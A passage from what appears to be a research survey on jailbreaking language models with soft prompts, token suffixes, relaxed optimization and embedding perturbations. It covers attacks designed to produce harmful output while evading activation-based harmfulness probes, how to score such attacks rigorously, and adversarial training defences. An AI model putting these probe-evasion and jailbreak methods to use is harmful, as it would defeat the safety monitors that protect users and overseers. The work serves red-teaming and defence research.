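The vector (0.5, 0.5) meets both conditions, but no token does. It is about 0.71 away from each of the three tokens, so rounding to the nearest token gives no single answer. Other vectors that meet both conditions do have a nearest token, but that token fails. For example, (0.55, 0.45) rounds to (1, 0), which the probe flags, and (0.45, 0.46) rounds to (0, 0), which doesn't produce the behavior.

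Rounding failed completely in an experiment with a harmless goal. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tried to make models answer English prompts in German. Akar produced target activations by adding a "German" direction to the residual stream, then searched for soft prompts and hard-token suffixes that would reproduce those activations.

Akar tested soft prompts with the German direction at two strengths. At the lower strength, the soft prompts worked on 29 of 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 28 of 30 for Qwen3-1.7B. Suffixes of the same length worked on 16 and 24, respectively. When Akar replaced each vector in the soft prompts with its nearest real token, the text produced no German replies.

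The exact size of the gap between soft prompts and suffixes is uncertain. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised the suffix result from 16 to 21, which Akar considers within the normal variation between runs. At the higher strength, which was double the lower one and Akar's default for the German tests, suffixes overtook soft prompts on Qwen3, with 29 successes to 21. Many of the soft-prompt replies were empty, probably because the target had pushed the activations to extreme values. A vector search can match its target more closely than a token search, but this helps only if the target produces the desired behavior.

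### Adding a second or third requirement

In the three-token example, an attacker who faced no probe could use either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Adding the probe rules out both. Under the same requirement, a vector search still has a triangle of solutions, with corners at (0.3, 0.6), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6).

A real suffix has many positions, and tokens that fail separately may work together. Suppose the attacker fills two positions, and both the model's behavior and the probe's score depend on the average of the two vectors. Using (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which produces the behavior and avoids the probe. Of the nine ways to fill the two positions, four produce the behavior, and two of those also avoid the probe. With a realistic vocabulary, a second requirement is therefore more likely to make solutions rarer than to eliminate them. In this example, however, a probe that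 scored each position separately and kept the highest score would flag all four.

Each step of a token search takes more computation when solutions are rarer. Suppose one in 50 shortlisted swaps brings the model closer to the desired behavior, and one in ten of those also leaves the probe's score no worse. A batch of 500 candidates would contain ten useful swaps without the probe but only one with it. If a fluency constraint rejected 19 out of 20 of the remaining swaps, the search would need about 20 batches to find a usable one. These proportions are invented, and the requirements may overlap more or less in practice, but each new filter reduces the number of usable swaps.

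The search also becomes more likely to get stuck. A swap that helps with one requirement may hurt another, and a second swap that would repair the damage may not help by itself. The algorithm would have to test the two together, but there are trillions of pairs.

With vectors, each requirement has its own gradient. Unless two gradients are exactly opposite, some small step improves both requirements. The search can still reach a point where the requirements conflict, but having 65,536 numbers to adjust makes this less likely.

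Cardoso and colleagues found both problems in their work on features. When they searched for text that activated two features at once, some pairs were incompatible, for example because the two features responded to different words at the same position. They succeeded with pairs in which one feature responded to specific words and the other to a broad context.

They also tested whether a fluency penalty would help the search by steering it away from unproductive gibberish. Stronger penalties made the results worse across the whole set of 50 mostly difficult features, even though this experiment involved no attack and no filter to evade.

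Fluency can help when the goal is easy to put into words. Akar searched for a universal suffix, a single suffix that would make Gemma-2-2B answer many different prompts in German. It worked on 22 of 30 new prompts. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the final version worked on 29. Answering in German is such a goal, so the rewrite probably gave the search a better starting point. Rewriting the suffix in the same way generally lowered success when the goal was to overcome refusals.

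### Relaxation methods

Relaxation methods use small steps for most of the search but still end with real tokens. In one common form, the vector at each position starts as a weighted average of the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary. The algorithm adjusts the weights by following the gradient and gradually forces them to concentrate on a single token. At the end, it keeps the token with the largest weight at each position.

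In the three-token example, (0.5, 0.5) is an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the weights shift to 70% and 30%, the vector becomes (0.7, 0.3), and the probe flags it. Gradual hardening can't find a working token if none exists. In a larger vocabulary, though, it can reveal this kind of failure while the search can still move elsewhere, whereas rounding at the end reveals it only after the search is over.

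Another approach keeps the vectors near real tokens throughout. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that pulls each vector toward the average token embedding, because most real embeddings lie close to that average. The paper compares the results with GCG and with an ordinary soft prompt rounded in the same way. The table gives the paper's stricter measure of success on 200 harmful requests per model. These tests did not involve a probe.

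| Model | GCG | Soft prompt, then rounding | Soft prompt with penalty, then rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10% | 5% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 14% | 48% |
| Falcon-7B | 45.5% | 13% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 24.5% | 60.5% |
| MPT-7B | 42% | 17% | 42% |

The penalty greatly improved the rounded results on every model. It beat GCG on three models and tied on the other two, and ran about a hundred times faster. The rates include any requests that a model would have answered without a suffix, so even the low rates for ordinary soft prompts may overstate how well they work after rounding.

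Soft-GCG, a more recent method, uses token mixtures. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, report that it found a suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat in about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. The suffix also had a higher measured success rate. The researchers had expected to need some ordinary GCG steps at the end to repair damage from the final choice of tokens, but those steps were unnecessary.

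The speed figure is more convincing than the success rate. Cakar and colleagues generated only one suffix per configuration in their longest runs, and they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. That measure can greatly overstate success. In a separate test in the same paper, GCG had a success rate of 76% by that measure but 0% according to each of two classifiers that judged whether the replies were harmful. Even plain requests with no suffix scored 39% on the phrase measure.

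Soft-GCG also did much worse on larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family. By the phrase measure, it succeeded 57.7% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model, 33.6% on the 4-billion-parameter model and never on the 12-billion-parameter model. Safety training may explain some of the failures. So may Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, because the method has to adjust a weight for every token at every position. Cakar and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

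A faster search can still help when individual runs are unreliable. In the time GCG takes for one run on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an attacker could run Soft-GCG about 30 times from different starting points and keep the best suffix. Cakar and colleagues did not test Soft-GCG against a probe, so it is unclear whether better search would let token attacks match vector attacks on probes.

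## How to score an attack that must do two things at once

Joint success is the share of attempts in which the model gives a harmful answer and the probe does not flag it. To measure it, a tester fixes the probe's threshold, then records whether the probe flags each attempt and judges whether the output is harmful.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from benign data alone, and the tester should fix it before running the attack. A tester who has already seen the attack's scores can choose a threshold that catches the attack, but an operator facing a new attack can't. With 1,000 benign prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the tester puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest benign score, so the probe flags ten of them. The tester then measures recall at the same threshold.

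A threshold chosen to give a target false-positive rate often gives a different rate on new data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) set thresholds to flag 10% of benign cases in a calibration set. With its threshold set this way, one monitor on Qwen3.6 flagged only 1.3% of new benign cases and 54% of the harmful ones.

The false-positive rate also depends on where the benign data comes from. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect cyberattacks in long sessions with an AI agent. They set its threshold to flag 5% of benign sessions. On held-out benign sessions it flagged 5.4% overall, but 2.5% of the synthetic ones and 19.3% of those from the security company Gray Swan (with a standard error of 8.6 points). On a separate set of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions it flagged 0.56%. A report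 should therefore give both the target rate and the observed rate.

Recall depends heavily on whether the target is 1% or 5%. The table shows how many harmful passages several monitors in the same study caught at each target. The first four monitors read activations, while Kimi K3 is a language model that reads the text.

| Monitor | Recall at the 1% setting | Recall at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
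| Recurrent probe (the study's main design) | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Global-attention probe | 57.3% | 95.5% |
| MLP probe | 50.3% | 83.3% |
| Fixed-query attention probe | 43.4% | 88.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% |

The recurrent probe missed 35% of harmful passages at the stricter 1% setting and 7% at the looser 5% setting. A paper that tested soft prompts at 1% could therefore report five times as many evasions as one that tested suffixes at 5%, even if neither attack affected the probe.

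The ranking of the monitors also changes. The global-attention probe overtook the recurrent probe at the 5% setting, but it flagged 16.0% of benign passages, compared with 10.8% for the recurrent probe. Both had the same 5% target, which applied to whole sessions, not individual passages.

### Avoiding a refusal and giving a useful answer

The simplest way to judge an output is to check it for refusal phrases, as Cakar and colleagues did. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, often called prefix matching, with GPT-4o's judgment of what the answers meant. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for eight attacks on three open models, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Qwen3-30B followed the StrongREJECT rubric, which gives refusals zero and scores other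 answers on how specific and convincing they are.

| Study | Attack | Target | No refusal phrase | Harmful in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GCG suffixes | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | GCG suffixes | Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GCG suffixes | Average of three models | 66.0% | 26.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | PAIR rewriting | Average of three models | 91.3% | 20.7% |
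| Nguyen and colleagues | Translation into less common languages | Average of three models | 96.0% | 2.7% |

PAIR beat GCG by 25 points when attacks were scored by refusal phrases, but trailed it by 6 when they were scored by the rubric. The attacks had different numbers of tries, so neither ranking compares them fairly, but the change in order comes from the scoring. Translation was the best of the eight attacks under refusal-phrase scoring and the worst under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from one model, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

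An apparent improvement can disappear in the same way. When Tan and colleagues added randomness to GCG's search, the success rate on the Llama model rose from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by prefix matching, but showed no clear change as judged by GPT-4o.

Scoring by refusal phrases can also undercount successful attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes replies that open with a refusal and then provide harmful material, and replies that sound cooperative but are too vague to use. It treats refusal as an intermediate signal and bases the final judgment on the content.

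Judgments of content also vary in strictness. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes standards ranging from counting any non-refusal, which breaks the model's policy even if the answer is wrong, to counting only answers that someone could act on. The paper uses the strict standard, which requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. This can miss cases where the model should have refused regardless of how good its answer was. For a probe meant to prevent misuse, the strict standard is closer to the harm that matters, but a tester can score the same outputs by both standards and report both figures.

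Prefix matching is especially misleading when a probe scores the reply. If an attack makes the model repeat the request or produce nonsense, the reply contains no refusal phrase and may contain nothing harmful for the probe to detect. Prefix matching would count that failure as a joint success.

### Errors of automated judges

Judging meaning requires people or another model, and models make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were not harmful. Three small general-purpose models, prompted as judges, caught only 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9% of the harmful responses. Gao did not tune their prompts, which may explain some of the misses. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful response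 reversed 39% to 88% of these models' correct verdicts, compared with 0.4% of the classifier's.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors change a success rate:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge counts as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts. Gao's results imply an FPR of about 16% for the HarmBench classifier. If an attack truly succeeds 5% of the time, the classifier would report

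$$0.974 \times 0.05 + 0.16 \times 0.95 \approx 0.20.$$

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. With the measured precision of 83.5%, this gives about 17%, still more than three times the true rate. The result is too high because about 45% of the responses in Gao's set were harmful, and precision falls when true successes are rarer. Solving the formula for $\alpha$ works better if the tester measures the judge's error rates on outputs from the attack being tested.

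Those error rates can differ between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% each. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of errors on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They suggest that gibberish suffixes may produce odd outputs that judges wrongly count as harmful, and they cite a judge that did so for responses containing only special markers. Soft prompts could cause similar errors, since many of the replies to them in Akar's stronger test were empty.

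In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 attack responses that an automated StrongREJECT scorer had classified as harmful. They judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the instructions to work. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses to slightly altered prompts had the highest success rate before correction for precision and the lowest afterward.

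The same paper found that four other judges performed close to chance, but its sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the easy refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better agreement on 400 responses that included refusals. The best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, though the dataset came from the same work as JADES. On 330 harder responses with no outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled successful were. High accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the doubtful cases that often determine an attack's success rate.

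### Counting both conditions on the same attempt

Suppose an attack makes 100 attempts, of which 60 produce harmful output, and the probe flags 50 of the 100. These totals don't determine how many attempts both produced harmful output and evaded the probe. The table shows three ways the same totals could arise.

| Case | Harmful, unflagged | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, unflagged | Harmless, flagged |
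|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest joint success | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Conditions independent | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Highest joint success | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

If $H$ is the share of attempts with harmful output and $U$ is the share the probe leaves unflagged, the joint success $J$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ H + U - 1) \le J \le \min(H,\ U).$$

Multiplying the two averages gives 30%, but this is correct only if the conditions are independent, which they probably aren't. A working probe flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, which pushes the joint success rate toward 10%. An attack that disrupts the model's activations may also lower the probe's score and ruin the answer on the same attempts. But if the model refuses because of the same internal signal that the probe reads, suppressing that signal could satisfy both conditions at once and push the rate toward 50%.

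Recall is informative here only if the tester measures it on the attempts that produced harmful output. The probe flags half of all attempts in every row of the table, but it catches 83% of the harmful outputs in the first row and 17% in the last. With $R$ as the recall on harmful outputs, the joint success is

$$J = H \times (1 - R).$$

Alfano and colleagues measured joint success on recorded attacks from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With the probe at the 5% setting, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged, so the probe flagged about 93% of the successes. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so the attack was not adaptive.

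The result looks less reassuring when counted by behavior. Of the 88 harmful behaviors Shade attempted, 16 (18%) still had at least one unflagged success, down from 77 without the probe. The rate per behavior is a better guide to what a persistent attacker might achieve than the rate per attempt, which measures how often a single try works.

More tries raise the second figure even when the attack doesn't improve. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that allowed one method 392 responses per request and GCG one. They also sampled 50 answers to each request from Llama-2-7B-Chat at a high randomness setting, without any jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of requests.

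Separate averages can also mislead when an attacker makes several attempts at the same request. If the first attempt is harmful but flagged, and the second is unflagged but refused, each condition has been met once. Scoring the conditions separately for that request would give 100% on both, even though the joint success rate is zero because no single attempt met both.

Timing can also change the count. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2,660 of the 2,828 harmful sessions in their main test set, but in 795 of the flagged sessions the first flag came after the first harmful passage. A late flag counts as a detection only if the system can still withhold the answer.

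Judge errors affect joint success more than they affect the plain success rate, because a good probe flags most harmful outputs and the unflagged ones are mainly harmless. Suppose 50 attempts are unflagged and only 2 of those are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and mislabels 10% of harmless ones as harmful would report about 7 joint successes. A person can usually read all of the apparent joint successes when there are this few.

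### How many cases are enough

Suppose an attack produces 20 harmful outputs and the probe flags none. The measured recall is zero, but the true detection rate could be higher. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit after zero events in $n$ independent cases. For a one-sided 95% bound and 20 cases, it is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

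The true detection rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that a probe is robust. If none of 20 attacks gets past the probe, the true joint success rate could also be as high as about 14%. This limit falls to 3% after 100 attempts without a success, and a tester needs 299 such attempts to bring it below 1%.

The usual error bars fail in this situation. The standard formula gives an interval of zero width when every result is the same, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. An attack that succeeds on 10 of 40 requests has a 95% Wilson interval of 14% to 40%.

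These calculations assume independent cases. Twenty attempts on each of five requests provide less information than one attempt on each of 100 requests, and testing one universal suffix on 100 requests shows little about how well another run of the search would do. The benign sample also needs to be large, because with 100 benign prompts, a single unusual prompt determines the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

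### What a report must state

Before comparing two attack types, a reader needs the following for each:

- the model, the probe and its pooling rule, and the attacker's access to both
- the benign data used to set the threshold, with the target and observed false-positive rates
- the set of requests, the number of attempts on each, and whether the success rate counts attempts or requests
- the point by which the probe must flag an attempt for it to count as blocked
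- the definition of a harmful answer, the judge, and the judge's error rates on human-labelled outputs from that attack
- the success rate with the probe off, the recall on harmful outputs, and the joint success counted attempt by attempt
- the raw counts and an interval suited to the sample size

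## Results with altered embeddings and soft prompts

Most researchers who test embedding attacks measure only whether the model complies, without running a probe. The success rates they report are still an upper limit on how often the same attacks would both make the model comply and evade a probe.

### Soft prompts and safety training

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues added soft prompts to harmful requests on four open 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. They put no limit on the size of the vectors. When they fitted a separate soft prompt to each request, at least 99.4% of requests in every configuration eventually produced a reply without a refusal phrase, with the lowest rate on Vicuna.

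These rates count a request as a success if the attack worked at any point during the search. On Llama-2, one configuration succeeded on 68.5% of requests when the researchers scored only the first reply that opened as intended, and on 100% when they counted every reply during the search.

They also fitted a universal soft prompt to 130 requests and tried it on the other 390 in the set. It succeeded on 93.6% of them, compared with 88.8% for a version of Llama-2 that they had fine-tuned to remove its safety training.

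These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023, and success was measured by looking for refusal phrases, which is unreliable. A toxicity classifier rated the replies of three of the four models as significantly more toxic under attack, but the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct. Soft prompts succeed much less often in more recent tests, which use stricter scoring and allow fewer attempts per request.

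### Changing the request's own embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues did not alter the request's own embeddings because they expected that doing so would make the replies worse. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* tested this expectation on 520 requests from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench. A reply counted as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. Each cell in the table gives the AdvBench rate, then the HarmBench rate.

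| Model | Altered embeddings | Soft prompt | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7% / 49.7% | 46.2% / 33.4% | 29.0% / 21.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 71.7% / 45.6% | 49.2% / 39.4% | 37.5% / 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% / 37.5% | 18.3% / 24.1% | 8.5% / 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6% / 50.0% | 18.1% / 16.9% | 23.5% / 19.4% |

Altering the embeddings had the highest success rate in every comparison, but this attack was allowed up to four tries at each request while the others were allowed one. The paper measures first-try success only by checking responses for refusal phrases. By that measure, the first try did worse than the soft prompt on three of the four models, on both benchmarks. On Llama-2 and AdvBench, for example, it succeeded on 21.7% of requests, compared with 40.6% for the soft prompt. However, the measure is unreliable here, since it gives the full attack on Qwen3 a success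 rate of 38.7%, compared with 72.7% from the judges. It is therefore unclear how much of the lead comes from the extra tries.

The embedding perturbation could also adjust every position in the prompt, while the soft prompt attack could adjust only a short block of added vectors.

The replies mostly stayed on topic. Of 3,360 replies to prompts with altered embeddings, both judges rated 63.6% harmful, and they disagreed on 13.9%. Another 3.4% were refusals. The remaining 19.0% contained no refusal phrase but were harmless, such as a supposed bomb recipe that listed flour, water and baking powder. The concern about damaging the request therefore applied to only a minority of replies.

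The changes were small enough that rounding each vector to its nearest token gave back the original prompt exactly. An attacker who could send only text would therefore gain nothing from rounding. The paper presents the unchanged text as helping the attack avoid notice. That would help against a filter that looks for strange suffixes, but a text classifier would still receive an openly harmful request.

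An attacker may not need to optimize the changes to the embeddings. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, added random noise to the prompt's embeddings and kept drawing new noise until the model gave a harmful answer. They tried this on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked as unsafe.

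| Model | Plain requests | Token suffix | Soft prompt | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |

These figures count a request as broken if any run succeeded. The plain requests, suffixes and soft prompts had 20 runs each, but the researchers allowed more for noise when 20 were not enough. Each noise run also used a new input, while the 20 runs of a soft prompt repeated the same one. The 100% shows the success rate a persistent attacker can reach on these models, but it is a poor guide to how often a single draw of noise works.

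The last two models answer almost every plain request, so their results show little about how well any attack works. On Mistral-7B, the soft prompt lowered the success rate from 99% to 70%. Across the other four models, the average success rate was 79% for soft prompts, 66% for suffixes and 23% for plain requests.

The noise attack needs only a way to supply vectors, not gradients or knowledge of the weights, so a hosted service that accepted embeddings would be exposed even if it kept its model secret. A probe might do better against noise than against an optimized attack, because the noise isn't chosen to lower the probe's score and the probe has another chance to flag the attacker each time they draw new noise. Dubey and colleagues did not test this.

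### Limits on size and universal soft prompts

A claim that a model withstands embedding attacks means little without a limit on how far the vectors may move. In a bounded attack, the attacker can replace each embedding $e_i$ with

$$e_i + \delta_i, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance allowed. Suppose an embedding is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the limit is 10% of that length, or 0.5. The attacker can move it to $(3.3, 4.4)$, which is exactly 0.5 away, but not to $(4, 4)$, which is 1 away.

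The limit on perturbation size can determine whether an attack succeeds. Xhonneux and colleagues trained several models to resist bounded perturbations, and these models resisted them better than the originals did. When the researchers removed the limit, the attack reduced its loss to about zero on every model, trained or original. At that loss, the models began a compliant answer to every request.

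Some attacks fall between these two cases. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization* penalizes large changes without forbidding them, and its changes stayed small in practice. A soft prompt has no original embedding to stay close to, so researchers usually limit only its length. A longer soft prompt doesn't always work better. When Schwinn and colleagues lengthened universal soft prompts for Vicuna, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2%.

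Requiring one soft prompt to serve many requests adds a different kind of limit, because the best universal soft prompt can't have a lower average loss than the best individual ones. For example, suppose the soft prompt is a single number $x$, and two requests have losses $(x - 0.2)^2$ and $(x - 0.6)^2$. Separate soft prompts of 0.2 and 0.6 bring both losses to zero, but the best shared value, 0.4, leaves a loss of 0.04 on each.

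A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better answer, though, so a universal soft prompt can still draw out more correct answers than individual ones. Schwinn and colleagues found this with a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With no attack, the model answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for ordinary Llama-2. The best universal soft prompt recovered 30.9% of the answers, and the best individual ones recovered 25.5%. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that an individual soft prompt overfits, becoming very good at producing the target opening but worse at drawing out information stored in the model.

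That explanation is plausible, but the gap is only three questions. A question also counts toward the attack rates if a correct answer appears at any point in the search. Asking the model each question 100 times at a high randomness setting, with no soft prompt, recovered 27.8%.

Once someone has found a universal soft prompt, anyone who can supply vectors to the same model can reuse it without repeating the search.

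### Embedding attacks on monitored models

An attack that only makes the model comply may leave a probe working, as a 2026 case study of two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, illustrates. Both models had undergone obfuscated adversarial training, which Bailey and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method trains the model, not the probe, to keep signs of harmful content readable in its activations during an attack. It aims to make attackers search longer, not to make evasion impossible.

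Six linear probes at different layers scored the tokens of each model's reply, and the reply was flagged if their average score passed a threshold. This threshold flagged 5 of 500 benign calibration examples (a 1% false-positive rate) and none of 20 further benign prompts. The attacker had full access to the model and the probes and could make bounded changes to the prompt's embeddings.

The probes flagged every reply when the attack sought only compliance. They flagged 0 of 60 cases on each model when the attack was adaptive and had the largest search budget, though the replies still averaged about 0.81 for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The probes caught some of the attacks that had smaller budgets. Anyone claiming that a probe resists embedding attacks therefore needs to report how much searching the attacker did.

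The 60 cases came from only 20 requests, each attacked from three starting points. The true detection rate could be as high as about 5% if all 60 cases were independent, or about 14% if there were effectively only 20 independent cases. Either way, detection was very poor in this setting.

The harmfulness figure is less certain. The 0.81 is an average score, not the percentage of replies that were harmful, and no human checked the automated scoring. Automated StrongREJECT scores have been unreliable on other attack responses, so the number of usable harmful answers could be considerably lower.

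The case study also covers only one training run per model size and one fixed attack setting. It included no matching models without the special training, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also can't show that the larger model was more robust because of its size. It does show that these probes failed against an attacker with full access, even though the models' training was meant to prevent this.

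### Training against embedding attacks

A developer can also train the model to refuse under attack without using a probe. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with bounded embedding perturbations. At each training step, an algorithm finds a small change to a harmful request's embeddings that makes a harmful reply more likely. The training then adjusts the model's weights to make that reply less likely and a refusal more likely. Ordinary conversations in the training data keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

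The protection carried over well to token suffixes but less reliably to PAIR's rewritten requests. The table gives success rates on 40 harmful requests before and after training.

| Model | GCG suffixes | PAIR rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |

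The improvement came from including attacks in the fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini without attacks, the success rate of suffix attacks changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, or one request. Across differently trained versions of Gemma, loss under embedding attack and loss under suffix attack had a correlation of 0.99.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation by deriving a bound on a simplified transformer's error under token attacks. The bound falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations, so training against embedding attacks also protects against token attacks. This fits Xhonneux and colleagues' finding that larger perturbations in training made their models more robust but less useful. However, the proof concerns simplified linear models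 and doesn't explain why Mistral-7B stayed so vulnerable to rewriting.

### Adding rewritten requests

*MixAT* addresses the weakness against rewritten requests by training on them. In about half of the training batches, it rewrites harmful requests using persuasion techniques and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten versions, so the perturbations cover the region around the rewritten request instead of the original. The other batches use the original wording.

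The paper tested seven kinds of text input, including the plain request, on 40 harmful requests. The first three columns of results show how often at least one of the seven succeeded. The last column shows success for GCG suffixes alone, in the same order.

| Model | No extra training | Embedding attacks only | Mixed training | GCG suffixes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% | 85%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
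| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% | 47.5%, 7.5%, 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% | 70%, 5%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 70%, 12.5%, 7.5% |

Training on embedding attacks alone greatly reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on every model, but at least one text attack still worked on most requests. Mixed training removed much of this remaining weakness. It gave little or no more protection against suffixes than training on embedding attacks alone, and on Llama3-8B it gave less. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered the suffix success rate on Llama3-8B to 2.5%, but training took several times as long.

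With 40 requests, these figures are imprecise. A rate of 15% is six successes, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 29%. But the drop from at least 82.5% to at most 25% on the three larger models is too big for sampling error to explain.

How the training combines the attacks also matters. When the researchers trained Llama3-8B on rewritten requests and embedding perturbations separately, at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% when they applied the perturbations to the embeddings of the rewritten requests. The rate was 52.5% when they prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, because a fixed set of attacks goes out of date as the model learns.

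However, the training also makes the models refuse many safe requests. Before training, all four models answered at least 98% of the safe prompts in XSTest. After training on embedding attacks alone, they answered 42% to 52%, and after mixed training, 40% to 74%. Harmless but alarming prompts of this kind also cause false alarms in harmfulness probes, so if a developer combines this training with a probe, the model could refuse the same users' safe requests that the probe wrongly flags.

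Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how much each training example counts. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the average loss, so a few requests on which the attack works very well may have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, gives example $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp(L_i / \tau),$$

where $L_i$ is the model's loss on that example under attack and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favors hard cases. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, setting $\tau = 1$ gives them weights of 12% and 88%. Setting $\tau = 10$ gives 45% and 55%, which is close to an ordinary average.

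The weighting helped most where earlier training had left the model vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues added it to one of the Xhonneux methods on Mistral-7B, the average success rate across four kinds of text attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced the average to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Another version lowered the average from 6.25% to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness. The four attacks did not include PAIR, which had exposed the main weakness of training on embedding attacks, so the averages probably make the method look better than it is.

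For a monitored model, this training lowers the share of attempts that produce harmful output. Suppose a probe catches 80% of harmful outputs and training cuts the success rate of suffix attacks from 47.5% to 7.5%, as it did on Llama3-8B. If the probe's recall stays the same, the share of attempts that produce harmful output and evade the probe falls from 9.5% to 1.5%. But the training changes the model's activations, so the developer would have to remeasure recall and might have to refit the probe.

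*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used probes to guide the fine-tuning of two models. Harmfulness scores stayed low under GCG suffixes and under attacks that write the start of the model's reply, provided the training kept updating the probes. The paper calls this a proof of concept that can't establish security, because neither attack was adaptive.

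## Results with real tokens and fluent text

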